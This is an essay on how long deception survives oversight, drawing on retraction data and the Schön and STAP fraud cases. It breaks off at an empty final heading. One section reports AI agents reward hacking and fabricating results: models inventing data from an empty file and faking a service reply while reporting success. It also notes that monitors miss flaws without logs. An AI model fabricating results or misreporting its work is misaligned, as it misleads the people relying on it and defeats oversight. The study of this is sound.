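# How long deception survives oversight: evidence from scientific fraud and from AI systems

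## What is measured when deception outlasts oversight

In 2000, *Anesthesia & Analgesia* published a letter from Peter Kranke and colleagues, who found the data in 47 articles by the Japanese anesthesiologist Yoshitaka Fujii implausible. *Retraction of articles written by Dr. Yoshitaka Fujii* (Miller, 2012) reports that Fujii's university dismissed him in February 2012 and that the *Canadian Journal of Anesthesia* retracted 17 of his articles that September.

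How long does this kind of deception last inside a system that exists partly to catch it, and what ends it sooner? Science is a good place to look because its fraud cases have recorded dates. People who build AI systems now need the answer too, because their systems write software, run experiments and draft research papers, often faster than anyone can check the results. Some of that work looks finished when it is not.

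### Fabrication, falsification and error

The US Office of Research Integrity oversees research funded by the Public Health Service, and Kennedy (2024), in *Addressing researcher fraud*, counts its misconduct rules among the most detailed and widely applied. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research misconduct* (2020) defines fabrication as making up data or results and recording or reporting them, as when a chemist writes down a measurement that nobody took. Falsification means changing or omitting data, or manipulating materials or equipment, so that the record misrepresents the research. For example, a chemist might take ten measurements and leave out the three that don't fit the curve. The rules also cover plagiarism, but that concerns who gets credit for an idea and doesn't affect whether the findings are true.

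The definition excludes honest error, though an honest error can put the same wrong number in print. A finding of misconduct requires evidence that the researcher more likely than not acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, under the rules in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition, as of August 2026. The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) suggests how a university might tell the two apart. Investigators can look for a pattern in the researcher's other papers and grant applications, and ask whether a competent person could plausibly have made the mistake. If there are many errors, they can also check whether most of them pushed the data toward the hypothesis. This last test seems the most informative, because honest errors should push the data in both directions.

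Nearly all of this requires the original records. An outsider who spots an impossible number in a published table can say that something is wrong, but usually can't tell whether it is fraud or an honest mistake, and people tend to assume the latter. Miyakawa (2020), a journal editor, writes in *No raw data, no science* that editors and reviewers strongly tend to make this assumption.

### The checks a scientific claim passes

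Co-authors, who read the drafts and know their own part of the work, are the first check on fraud. The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Perfect Scientific Crime?*, argues that they are often the only people with a realistic chance of catching a skilled fraudster. But a researcher who keeps control of the data can run a real experiment with colleagues and replace the numbers afterwards. Miyakawa doubts that every co-author of a large paper could go through all the raw data, meaning the unprocessed measurements and images.

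Peer review comes next. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few specialists, who judge whether the methods suit the question and whether the conclusions follow. They base this judgment on the authors' account of the work. *The changing forms and expectations of peer review* quotes an earlier study of peer review that left out fraud, mainly because reviewers and editors have so little ability to identify it.

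At his own journal, *Molecular Brain*, Miyakawa requested the raw data for 41 of 180 manuscripts before sending them to review, typically because the results looked "too beautiful to be true". Authors withdrew 21 of them. He rejected 19 of the remaining 20 for insufficient data, including seven in which the raw data did not match the results. Fourteen of the 40 withdrawn or rejected manuscripts later appeared in other journals. This suggests that ordinary review lets through papers that would fail if an editor asked for the underlying data. The numbers do not give a rate of fraud, because he chose suspicious manuscripts and some authors may have withdrawn only to avoid the extra work. Requesting data may also be practical. *Let referees see the data* (2016), an editorial in a journal that publishes descriptions of datasets, reports that the journal's referees evaluate data without unreasonable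 burden.

In a replication, another team repeats the experiment to test whether the effect appears again, without needing to examine the first team's notebooks. Miyakawa cites replication efforts in which only 11% of cancer studies held up in one case and 20 to 25% in another, along with about 36% of psychology studies. Because failures are so common, a failed replication is weak evidence of fraud. A replication can also confirm a fabricated result if the fabricator guessed the right answer. Kennedy judges both replication and peer review generally ineffective at detecting fraud.

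Readers can object at any time after publication. Some, known as data sleuths, systematically search papers for duplicated images and for numerical patterns that real measurement rarely produces. According to *Can I trust this paper?*, people who falsify data tend to remove outliers, which leaves too little variation and effects that are too large. These checks work best against careless fabricators. Neuroskeptic worries that plausible invented data would never prompt anyone to ask where they came from. Even asking may not help much. When Miyakawa's team requested the raw data for 12 of the papers that had gone to other journals, ten requests got no reply, one was refused, and one produced a single sample per condition where there should have been six.

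Kennedy finds that first allegations come most often from whistleblowers, people with inside knowledge who report suspected misconduct. A credible allegation can lead to an institutional inquiry, usually at the researcher's own university. Under the US rules, the allegation must be specific enough to point to possible evidence. The university must then secure the original records, which nobody had to collect before this stage. It has 90 days, unless circumstances warrant longer, to decide whether a full investigation is justified, and it cannot find anyone guilty during the inquiry. The full investigation takes longer. Kennedy cites a reported minimum of ten months, which may be too low, and cases that took several years. The rules also exclude misconduct that occurred more than six years before the allegation, with exceptions for danger to public health and for researchers who keep using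 the suspect work.

Retraction, the formal withdrawal of a published paper, comes last. Journals retract papers, but Miller explains that they generally recognize only the findings of institutional investigations, so the editor mostly inspects the university's conclusion.

Most of this chain relies on documents that the researcher wrote. According to Neuroskeptic, science has no routine audits, which are checks of claims against original records. Regulated drug trials are the major exception. *Addressing researcher fraud* notes that US inspectors of these trials may request every record they need to reconstruct the study.

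### Two stages of delay

The time to first suspicion runs from the first deceptive act to the first recorded doubt by anyone. The time from suspicion to action runs from that doubt to a finding, a halt or a public correction. If the two are combined into a single total, readers can't tell which was long.

Take an invented chemist who starts making up measurements, publishes four papers a year from them and loses her job exactly ten years later, after 40 papers. In one version of her story nobody doubts her until a student compares the notebooks with the papers in year eight. In another, a reader writes to a journal after two years and the letter lies in a drawer for the next eight. Now apply a reform that halves one stage and leaves the other alone:

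| | Doubt after 8 years | Doubt after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| No reform | 10 years, 40 papers | 10 years, 40 papers |
| Time to first suspicion halved | 6 years, 24 papers | 9 years, 36 papers |
| Time from suspicion to action halved | 9 years, 36 papers | 6 years, 24 papers |

Mandatory sharing of raw data, random audits and statistical screening could all help people raise the first doubt sooner. They would do little to make institutions act on a warning once they receive it. Fujii, for example, was dismissed 12 years after a letter raised doubts about his work. Reducing such delays requires an editor or official with a duty to answer warnings by a deadline, and some protection for whoever sends them.

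Detection latency is the time from the first deceptive act until someone with power to act knows of it. It can end at the start of the second stage, at its end, or at any point between. If the editor in the invented case read the letter and understood that the data were false, latency was two years and the remaining eight were inaction. If no one read the letter, latency was close to ten years. Real cases are less clear, because an editor who prints a doubt does not yet know that it is correct. Researchers therefore often use the time to retraction, which runs from a paper's publication to its formal withdrawal. Both dates are public, but neither shows when anyone became suspicious.

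### Years, outputs and reliance

Calendar time is the easiest unit to record, and it matters because records disappear, witnesses leave and legal time limits expire. But it is a poor measure of how much false material accumulated.

That requires counting deceptive outputs. *Japanese doctor is heading for record number of retracted research papers* (Dyer, 2012) reports that an investigation concluded that Fujii faked 172 papers between 1993 and 2011. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) reports that an automated research system named FARS completed 100 papers in 228 hours in February 2026. Whatever the quality of those papers, a system working at that pace would complete 172 in a little over 16 days. A detection delay of one month, which would be very short by the standards of science, would allow time for more than 300.

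The remaining unit is reliance, meaning how much other people have built on the false result. A fabricated paper that nobody reads may do almost no harm in ten years. In medicine, Miller points out, practice usually changes after systematic reviews, which pool many trials, so false trials in a review can mislead doctors until someone redoes the analysis without them. Reliance can also continue after the other two counts end. A journal can retract one article, but Kennedy considers it infeasible to correct every publication that cited it.

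### AI agents and the people who check them

An AI agent is an AI model, typically a language model, that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It writes reasoning, takes an action such as opening a file or running a program, reads the result and repeats. The transcript records those actions and, if the developer keeps it, the written reasoning. A monitor is a person or program, often another language model, that checks agents' activity for signs of misconduct.

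Much of this misconduct is reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls a search tool, as the procedure requires, but then guesses the answer. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) dates the recognition of reward hacking as a practical safety problem to 2016. It also describes ImpossibleBench, a test whose coding tasks come with checks that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass every check only by breaking a rule.

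The behavior can look a lot like research fraud. Yang and colleagues gave seven models from early 2026 a set of 33 research tasks in which the only correct response was to admit failure. In the tasks with missing data, all seven models generated synthetic data, though some disclosed it. Given a file with nine column headings and no data, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows, gave an average bearing temperature and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file. When the researchers removed the instructions that pressed the models to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models invented data just as often.

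The comparison with science rests on the fact that overseers in both cases have to judge work without being able to check all of it. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested this on the output of automated research systems. A language model looked for methodological flaws, such as reporting only the experiments that scored well on the test data. It classified 51% of cases correctly from the finished paper alone, about the same as random guessing on a yes-or-no question, and 74% with the logs and code. These were flaws of method rather than outright fabrications, so the figures may not carry over to fabrication, but journal reviewers have the same difficulty when they see only the paper.

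Overseers of AI agents have an advantage because software can log an agent's actions as they happen, whereas a laboratory notebook depends on the scientist who keeps it. Other differences could help or hinder oversight. Agents work faster than scientists and in far greater numbers, and they may or may not report one another. How well the record of scientific fraud predicts delays in AI oversight should therefore be tested case by case.

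When applied to a machine, "deception" here means producing false appearances for a checker, whatever the system's inner states. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, uses a similar definition from the study of animal signals, in which a signal is deceptive if it leads the receiver to a false belief and to actions that benefit the sender, whether or not the sender intends it.

Some researchers want a stricter standard. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) counts a system as deceptive only if it misleads someone while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, shows what can go wrong without such a condition. A program might flip one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and not admit it, which looks like a cover-up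 even though the false report was not chosen for its effect on anyone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) also objects that purely behavioral language makes strategic deception hard to discuss, because calling a system strategic already credits it with beliefs.

Both objections matter when the question is why a system misled someone or whether it will do so again, but they matter less for measuring delay. Delay runs from when the false appearance goes out to when somebody acts on the deception, and an engineer who trusts invented bearing temperatures is in the same trouble either way. The broad definition does make deception harder to distinguish from plain error. A university committee can ask what a scientist intended, but with an agent the nearest substitute is to compare its report with its transcript. In one of the runs that Yang and colleagues describe,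 the model Qwen lacked the access key for an outside service, made up a complete reply from that service and delivered its analysis as if the call had succeeded. The analysis did not disclose this, so a checker would have had to go back to the transcript to find it.

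## What retraction records show about how long fabrication lasts

Researchers have measured the time to retraction for tens of thousands of papers. Fabricated or falsified work typically takes between one and a half and four years to be retracted, and more than six years for some senior and serial offenders. These figures probably underestimate how long fabrication lasts, mainly because the records include only papers that were retracted.

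### Delays in the main collections

*Falsified papers in high-impact journals were slow to retract* (2008) covers 63 papers that 14 prominent journals retracted over alleged falsification between 1980 and early 2006. The median time to retraction was 28 months. The median was 79 months when the misconduct implicated a senior researcher, compared with 22 months for junior researchers. The dates don't explain this gap, but colleagues may hesitate to accuse a senior researcher, or the senior researcher may control who sees the data.

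The falsified papers also looked ordinary. They had about as many authors and early citations as similar papers from the same journals, and they came from the same mix of countries, fields and funders. The only difference was that they more often had authors from several countries.

In *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?*, Steen, Casadevall and Fang (2013) studied a larger collection. It included all 2,047 English-language articles that PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, listed as retracted on 3 May 2012. Articles retracted for fabrication or falsification were retracted an average of 46.8 months after publication, compared with 26.0 months for those retracted for error.

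Prominent journals retracted fraudulent articles only slightly sooner than other journals did, even though they have more readers. Steen and colleagues measured prominence by impact factor, which reflects how often other papers cite a journal's articles, and found that it explained only about 1% of the variance in the delay before retraction. Impact factor is a crude measure of scrutiny, though, since a reader can cite a paper without checking anything in it.

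Articles by authors with more than five retractions stood for an average of 52.4 months before retraction, compared with 28.0 months for articles by other authors. Joachim Boldt, a German anesthesiologist, and his associates had 69 articles retracted in 2011 alone, between 6 and 149 months after publication. The range is wide because investigators who discover one fraud usually go on to check the author's other papers, so old and new ones are retracted together.

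An average over papers therefore understates how long a serial fraudster lasted. If someone publishes false papers at a steady rate for ten years and journals retract them all on the last day, the average paper has stood for only five years. For the 25 implicated authors in the 2008 study, the median time from first fraudulent paper to first retraction was 34 months. This measure is closer to detection latency, although it still includes the time the journal took to act.

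Joëts and Mignon (2025), in *Slaying the Undead*, used a much bigger source, the Retraction Watch Database, which catalogs retractions in every field. The 25,480 research articles they studied took an average of 1,045 days (about 34 months) to be retracted. The median was 640 days (21 months), because a minority of very old papers raises the mean. The slowest retraction came 81 years after publication. Some of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because some report means and others report medians.

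### Why the averages differ

*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median delay ranged from 41 days at IEEE, an engineering society, to 1,568 days at PLoS, an open-access publisher. These medians are not a reliable comparison of how quickly the two publishers find fabricated data. Nearly all of IEEE's retractions are of conference papers, and 9,526 of its 10,094 notices give little or no information about the cause. At PLoS, the most common reasons are concerns about data and duplicated images, which can take a long time to investigate.

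Mass retractions distort the averages too. In 2022 and 2023 the publisher Hindawi withdrew more than 8,000 papers after finding systematic manipulation of its editorial process. Many came from paper mills, businesses that produce and sell manuscripts. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* (Contreras-Muñoz, Zahn-Muñoz and colleagues, 2025) covers 408 retracted nursing papers, of which 254 were Hindawi papers withdrawn in 2023, nearly all for compromised peer review. Most of those 254 were about a year old. In this sample, papers retracted for misconduct took 1.42 years to retract and those retracted for honest error took 2.33, which reverses the usual order. A publisher that discovers a corrupt review process can remove thousands of recent papers without proving that any particular dataset is false, so these fast retractions are weak evidence of how long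 invented data last.

Retraction times look more alike across medical specialties. Vettori and Iudici (2026), in *Retractions in Rheumatology*, found a median time to retraction of 18 months for 381 rheumatology papers and 17 months for 15,308 papers in the rest of medicine. In rheumatology, retraction took 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* reports a longer median of about 26 months (805.5 days) overall and 28 months (849 days) for misconduct.

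The reasons journals give for retractions are also unreliable. Fang, Steen and Casadevall (2012), in *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications*, checked retraction notices against official findings and other public records. They reclassified 118 of the 742 retractions in an earlier study from error to fraud. One notice cited flaws in "methodological execution and data analysis", although a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication in the results. Researchers who rely on the notices alone will count some frauds as honest errors, which makes it harder to compare the retraction delays for fraud and error.

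### Why recent delays look short

A retraction study can count only papers that journals have already retracted. If researchers in 2012 look at papers from 2010, they can't see any delay much longer than two years, because a fraud that will take five years to surface isn't in the data yet. This bias, called truncation, makes delays look shorter for recent papers even when detection hasn't become faster.

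Suppose that fabricated papers take 48 months to come to light on average, and that each undetected one has the same chance of detection every month, about 2%. This chance is the hazard rate. When it stays constant, delays follow an exponential distribution, and the share of papers caught after *T* months is

1 − e^(−*T*/48)

while the average delay among the papers caught so far is

48 − *T* / (e^(*T*/48) − 1) months.

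If frauds last 48 months on average, and an undetected fraud has the same chance of being caught each month however old it is, 39% will have been caught after 24 months. Their average delay will be 11 months, less than a quarter of the true average for all frauds. The other 61% will last 72 months on average, because they have already lasted 24 and will last another 48 on average. Averaging the two groups in proportion to their size gives the overall figure of 48 months.

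| Months of observation | Share caught | Average delay among those caught |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 6 months |
| 24 | 39% | 11 months |
| 48 | 63% | 20 months |
| 120 | 92% | 37 months |
| 240 | 99% | 46 months |

Real retractions follow this model only roughly. Steen and colleagues found that the chance of retraction peaked about six months after publication and then fell. But for the older papers they studied, published up to 2002, the mean delay before retraction was 49.8 months and the standard deviation was 44.8. The mean and standard deviation of an exponential distribution are equal, so the model isn't a bad approximation.

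Retraction times for COVID-19 research are truncated. *Unraveling Retraction Dynamics in COVID-19 Research* (2024) gives an average time to retraction of 8.01 months. Intense scrutiny may have shortened that time, but the field was only about four years old, so no fraud in it could have lasted ten years.

A single case can matter a lot in retraction data. Steen and colleagues collected their data in May 2012, before journals had retracted Yoshitaka Fujii's papers, so their averages exclude his nearly two decades of fraud. Oppenlaender's data run to February 2026 and include 98 retractions for Fujii.

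### Whether detection is getting faster

Several studies report that the delay between publication and retraction is getting shorter. In the PubMed collection, the mean delay fell from 49.8 months for papers published up to 2002 to 23.8 months for those published later. Steen and colleagues took this as a sign that journals were retracting papers more quickly, but warned that many recent papers might still be awaiting retraction.

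Truncation could account for nearly all of the fall. If retractable papers appeared at an even rate from 2003 to May 2012, and the true mean stayed at 50 months, the observed mean would be about 26 months. Faster detection would then explain only about two months of the fall.

Grouping the same articles by year of retraction reverses the trend. The mean delay was 29.6 months for articles retracted up to 2002 and 33.8 months for those retracted afterwards. Fang and colleagues, who used the same 2,047 articles, therefore described delays as getting longer, perhaps because editors had begun to retract older articles. This grouping can also mislead, because a sudden effort to retract old fraudulent articles would raise the average even if editors were dealing with new ones faster.

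Joëts and Mignon, who also analyzed only retracted papers, estimate that the time to retraction falls by 7% with each later year of publication. In the 48-month model, cutting the observation period from ten years to nine lowers the visible average by about 5%, and cutting it from five years to four lowers it by 16%. A steady decline of around 7% is therefore roughly what one might see even if retractions were not getting faster.

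*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median delay before retraction was about 21 years for retracted papers published in 1992, and about two years for those published in the last decade of its data, which ends with 2021. Venturini and colleagues interpret this as faster detection. But they used data from October 2025, so a paper from 2021 could have a delay of at most about four years. Even if the true median were still 21 years, the few 2021 papers retracted within four years would have a median delay of just under two years.

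Some of the improvement is probably real, though. If papers not yet retracted had the same chance of retraction each year, the median delay among those caught so far would always be less than half the observation period. For papers from 1992, that would be less than about 17 years, but the observed median was 21. Most of those retractions must have come after about 2012, which suggests that journals became more willing or more able to retract papers, including old ones. Papers from the early 2010s had also been observed for more than a decade, long enough for long delays to appear, so truncation alone would not easily explain their median of two years.

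Vettori and Iudici found no such improvement in rheumatology, where the median was 21 months in 2000–2009, 16 in 2010–2019 and 17 in 2020–2023. Overall, the records show that retraction has become modestly faster at best, and they don't show whether any change came from earlier suspicion or quicker action by journals.

A better comparison would follow each year's papers for the same length of time, for example by counting retractions within three years of publication. Even then, a rising count could reflect more fraud, better detection or both. Venturini and colleagues estimate that the share of papers that journals eventually retract doubles every 5.6 years, and they say they can't separate the two explanations.

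### How long inquiries take

The time from suspicion to action is easier to study, because researchers can send complaints and count how many go unresolved. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, did this between November 2017 and April 2024, reporting 891 suspicious papers to editors and publishers with detailed reasons and writing again if they heard nothing for six months.

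By the end, journals had decided 263 cases. They retracted 152 papers, issued public warnings (known as expressions of concern) about 75, corrected six and took no action on 30. The estimated median wait for a decision was 38 months, and only 13% of cases ended within a year.

Fewer than a third of the cases had ended, so the authors estimated the median with the Kaplan–Meier method. It calculates, at each point in time, what share of the papers still waiting received a decision, and combines these shares into a curve. A paper reported ten months before the study closed and still undecided counts as waiting for ten months, then drops out of the calculation. This corrects for the study closing before most cases had ended, provided that the papers still waiting have prospects similar to those of the others. If editors settle the easy cases first, the true wait is longer than the estimate.

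An earlier version of the study, *Publishers’ Post-Publication Response on Concerns Regarding False Data in Clinical Research* (2024), describes the same 891 papers and 263 decisions but gives a median wait of 16 months. Its abstract doesn't explain the figure, but the calculation probably left out the undecided cases. If so, leaving them out shortened the median by more than half.

The 38 months also exceed the median time to retraction in most of the collections above, even though the count began only when someone complained. This is possible because those collections leave out every paper still waiting for a decision.

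Some publishers were much quicker than others. The median was 7 months at Karger (which had only nine cases), 28 months at Taylor & Francis and 42 months at Elsevier. The same team sent all the complaints, so differences in how publishers handle them probably explain part of the gap, although some cases may have been harder than others.

Reminders don't seem to help much. For *A randomised investigation of journal responses to academic and journalist enquiry* (2018), Bolland, Avenell and colleagues wrote to 12 journals about 23 clinical trials by a Japanese group. The journals had already received warnings about the trials, and the lead author had reportedly admitted that three other trials were fraudulent. Ten journals replied, and eight of those said they were investigating. Within five months, journals had retracted one of the 23 trials. Whether the letter came from academics or a journalist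 made no difference to how quickly the journals replied.

Official investigations also take a long time. Fang and colleagues cite an average of 20.5 months for 285 cases that the US Office of Research Integrity concluded between 2001 and 2010, with the longest lasting more than nine years. Delays can also follow one another, as in a case described in Retraction Watch's *A university's three year battle to retract papers with fake data* (2024). The University of Maryland finished its investigation in January 2020 and in 2021 alerted journals to 11 papers. The federal finding of misconduct came in August 2024, and six of the papers were still unresolved the following month.

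### Fabrication that nobody finds

The Kaplan–Meier method can account for undecided complaints because they are on record, but it can't account for fabricated papers that have never aroused suspicion, because nobody has a list of them.

Steen and colleagues estimated how many retractions were still to come. Journals had retracted 151 of the papers published in 2010. The researchers expected 68% of eventual retractions to arrive within three years, based on past delays, so they divided 151 by 0.68 and predicted a total of about 221. This correction for truncation is reasonable, but it assumes that journals retract every paper that deserves it within 200 months. One retraction in their data took 304 months, and the calculation leaves out any fraud that is never discovered.

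This makes average delay a poor measure of oversight on its own. A journal that published 100 fabricated papers, retracted the ten clumsiest within a month and never caught the rest would have an average time to retraction of under a month. If its oversight improved and it caught another 40 after five years each, the average would rise to about four years.

Retraction records can omit even known frauds. Fang and colleagues mention several articles by Mark Spector that remained in the literature even though his fabrication of data had been documented. Only one article by R. K. Chandra, who committed fraud in clinical trials, had been retracted, despite considerable evidence against others.

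Anonymous surveys give some idea of how much fraud the records miss. Steen and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 21 studies, covering 11,647 scientists, which concluded that about 2% had committed research fraud at least once. *Misconduct in science and medicine* attributes a similar figure to a 2009 survey by Daniele Fanelli and adds that some 15% of respondents knew of fraud by colleagues. By comparison, PubMed indexed 21.2 million articles between 1973 and 2011, and journals had retracted 890 of them, or about one in 24,000, for fraud or suspected fraud.

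One rate counts people over a career and the other counts papers, so they can't be compared directly. Suppose each scientist writes 50 papers in a career, always alone, and the 2% who cheat do so exactly once. Then one paper in 2,500 is fraudulent, about ten times the retraction rate. If each paper has five authors instead, and each scientist still has 50 papers, there are a fifth as many papers but the same number of fraudulent ones. The fraudulent share rises to one in 500, nearly fifty times the retraction rate. These assumptions are only illustrative, but it is hard to find plausible ones that eliminate the gap for that period.

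The gap may be narrower for recent papers. Venturini and colleagues report that journals have retracted 0.12% of papers from 2021, or about one in 830. But that figure covers retractions for every reason, including Hindawi's mass retractions over problems with peer review.

The surveys have serious weaknesses. People may not admit fraud even anonymously, and the answers vary widely. In one survey, 0.3% of 3,247 US scientists admitted falsifying data. Among 2,000 psychologists, 1.7% admitted it, but the researchers estimated the true share at 9%. Asking scientists about their colleagues avoids relying on confessions, but several people may report the same offender, and some of them may be wrong. In one survey, 2,212 scientists described 201 likely cases of misconduct over three years. We can't work out the number of offenders from this without knowing how many of the cases overlap.

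Examining the data directly avoids both problems. Shivantha and colleagues cite an examination of more than 500 randomized trials submitted to the journal *Anaesthesia*, in which the editor John Carlisle judged that 73 (14%) contained false data. These were submissions rather than published papers, and one field's trials may not resemble the rest of science. Still, 14% is more than a hundred times the share of 2021 papers that journals have retracted for any reason.

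## Failed replications: Jan Hendrik Schön and the STAP cells

Unlike retraction dates, two well-documented cases show which check exposed a fabrication. In both, other laboratories tried to repeat the work and failed. Jan Hendrik Schön, a German physicist at Bell Laboratories in the United States, published false results for more than two and a half years before his employer acted. Two Japanese-led papers on a new kind of stem cell, the STAP cell, were retracted after five months.

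### Schön's devices

Schön joined Bell Labs in 1998, according to Times Higher Education's *For whom the Bell tolls?*, and worked on field-effect transistors, in which a voltage applied across a thin insulating layer controls the current in a crystal underneath. He used organic (carbon-based) crystals and reported that they could act as lasers and even as superconductors, which carry current without resistance. His first real measurements at Bell Labs were disappointing, and Garisto (2022) reports in *September 2002* that he responded by altering the curves. The earliest paper that outsiders later connected to duplicated data appeared in *Science* in February 2000.

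Other laboratories could not get the same results. Doug Natelson, a physicist at Rice University, tried to reproduce the superconductivity that Schön had reported in 2001 in the plastic polythiophene. After failing for a few months, he still thought his own inexperience might be the reason, telling Garisto "I'm a neophyte at this".

Physicists who couldn't replicate Schön's results had sensible reasons to blame their own technique. The superconductivity he reported required an insulating layer that could withstand an electric field of up to 80 million volts per centimeter. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that groups trying to copy the work reached about 15 million. Schön made his layers on a single machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. Leo Kouwenhoven, a physicist at Delft, estimated in Delta's *Finally,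 We've Caught Hendrik* that rebuilding the devices might take a year.

A reputation for difficulty protects a false claim from failed replications. If a genuine method works only 5% of the time when other researchers try it, 20 independent attempts would all fail 36% of the time, so 20 failures would be weak evidence against it. If a genuine method works half the time, the chance of 20 straight failures is about one in a million.

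By autumn 2001 some physicists suspected that the difficulty of the experiments did not fully explain the failed replications. Kouwenhoven recalls rumors from that time, and his colleagues formed an e-mail group to collect problems in Schön's papers. Bell Labs managers also heard complaints that autumn, but Physics Today reports that they attributed the problems to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Garisto notes that Schön was publishing a paper every eight days in 2001. About seven months passed before anyone produced decisive evidence, enough time at that rate for about 26 more papers.

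That evidence came from the graphs. In April 2002, according to *Engineering Ethics*, anonymous Bell Labs researchers told Lydia Sohn, a physicist at Princeton, that two of Schön's papers from late 2001 resembled each other. The papers described transistors made from different materials, yet their curves had the same random noise. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) describes a match down to "each supposedly random wiggle", which two real measurements would not produce. Schön said he had mixed up the figures, which was possible for a single pair, and published a correction. But Paul McEuen of Cornell then found part of the same curve in the February 2000 paper, and he and Sohn found other matching sets. The suspicious figures came from six papers in all. Kouwenhoven heard the news by e-mail on 10 May, and McEuen told the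 head of Schön's group a day later.

Bell Labs formed an outside-led committee in late May. Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), in *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*, examined 24 allegations and found misconduct in 16. Schön had deleted almost all his raw data, and no working devices remained, but the committee obtained electronic drafts of his papers that still contained the numbers behind the graphs. In the polythiophene paper, two curves that supposedly came from different conditions were identical at all points but one after the committee divided one of them by 3.96. Attaching the wrong file by accident would not explain the rescaling. Elsewhere Schön had replaced measurements with a mathematical function. He told the committee he did this because a smoother curve "would look much better". Bell Labs fired him on 25 September 2002, as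 Durrani (2002), in *Bell Labs physicist fired for misconduct*, reported that day.

### What nobody asked to see

Beasley and colleagues found that no co-author or colleague had witnessed any of the most significant results. Schön's senior co-author, Bertram Batlogg, had asked him for additional data and experimental details, and later conceded that this was not enough. Requests like this are a poor test because a fabricator can invent the additional data too. Batlogg could have asked for the original files or watched a measurement, but he never went to Konstanz. Christian Kloc, who grew the crystals, told Physics Today that he supplied groups around the world and couldn't watch all of them make their measurements.

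The managers had better access to Schön's work than anyone else. Once they believed that he kept poor records, they had an ordinary reason to request them, and if they had, they would have learned that the raw data were missing. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, recalled that internal review had been much stricter in earlier years. After the scandal, Bell Labs began requiring researchers to archive their computer files and post manuscripts internally for comment.

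Journals also published Schön's papers with very little detail. According to *Engineering Ethics*, physicists expected his later papers to explain the methods more fully and grew irritated when they didn't. Donald Levy, who edited the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, defended the referees, arguing that they must assume good faith. But an editor can require a usable method, or the data behind a graph, without suspecting anyone of fraud. The journalist Eugenie Samuel Reich, quoted in Science 2.0's *Jan Hendrik Schön World Class Physics Fraud Gets Last Laugh*, argues that journal review even gave Schön "opportunities for additional fabrication".

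### The acid-bath stem cells

On 30 January 2014, *Nature* published two papers by Haruko Obokata of RIKEN, a Japanese research institute, and co-authors in Japan and at Harvard. The papers reported that ordinary mouse cells became pluripotent (able to turn into any cell type in the body) after a stress such as a short soak in weak acid. The authors named the effect stimulus-triggered acquisition of pluripotency, or STAP.

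The STAP procedure looked easy. *Transient acid treatment cannot induce neonatal somatic cells to become pluripotent* describes taking spleen cells from week-old mice, keeping them in acid for 25 minutes and growing them for up to seven days. The cells carry a gene that makes them glow green if they become pluripotent. Many stem-cell laboratories already had most of what they needed, and an attempt took about a week.

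Paul Knoepfler, a stem-cell researcher at the University of California, Davis, invited anyone to post results on a page of his blog, *STAP NEW DATA* (2014). The first failure appeared on 10 February, 11 days after the STAP papers were published. By 24 March the page had 11 reports and no clear success. Knoepfler warned that people with positive results might be saving them for a journal. Many contributors had also used cells other than those in the papers. The posts still helped explain what other laboratories were seeing. One researcher posted a promising green signal, then determined it was autofluorescence, a glow that cells can give off without the marker gene. Another researcher saw the same thing in March.

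Scientists again blamed the failed replications on the difficulty of the technique. Scientific American's *Acid-Bath Stem Cell Study under Investigation*, from 17 February, reports that none of the ten prominent researchers who answered a survey had managed to make STAP cells. One of them, Qi Zhou, declined to judge the papers by his own failure because "setting up the system is tricky". Sheng Ding, another stem-cell researcher, pointed out in The Scientist's *Stress-Induced Stem Cell Method Questioned* that only a few weeks had passed since publication.

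Readers were examining the figures at the same time. Science Integrity Digest's *Falsification* reports that the first serious doubts appeared within hours of publication, on Knoepfler's blog and on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. In the second week of February, commenters focused on a gel, an image in which DNA fragments form bands in parallel columns called lanes. *Are STAP stem cell Nature papers compromised* (2014) describes how a reader raised the brightness of the image and revealed straight lines around the third lane. The lines suggested that somebody had pasted the lane in. Two photographs of placentas, supposedly from different experiments, also looked alike.

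RIKEN's compliance office learned of the concerns on 13 February and began a preliminary inquiry that day, according to RIKEN's *Interim report on the investigation of the Obokata et al. articles* (2014). Its press office was still calling the findings "solid", much as Bell Labs managers had assumed Schön was merely untidy. By 18 February, a committee was in place to examine six items, and in findings dated 31 March it judged two of them to be misconduct. The Japan Times' *Obokata falsified data in STAP papers* (2014) reports that the committee classed the composite gel as falsification. It found fabrication in Obokata's use of images that closely resembled some in her doctoral thesis, where they showed a different experiment. RIKEN rejected her appeal on 8 May, and *Nature* retracted both papers on 2 July.

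### How long each stage took

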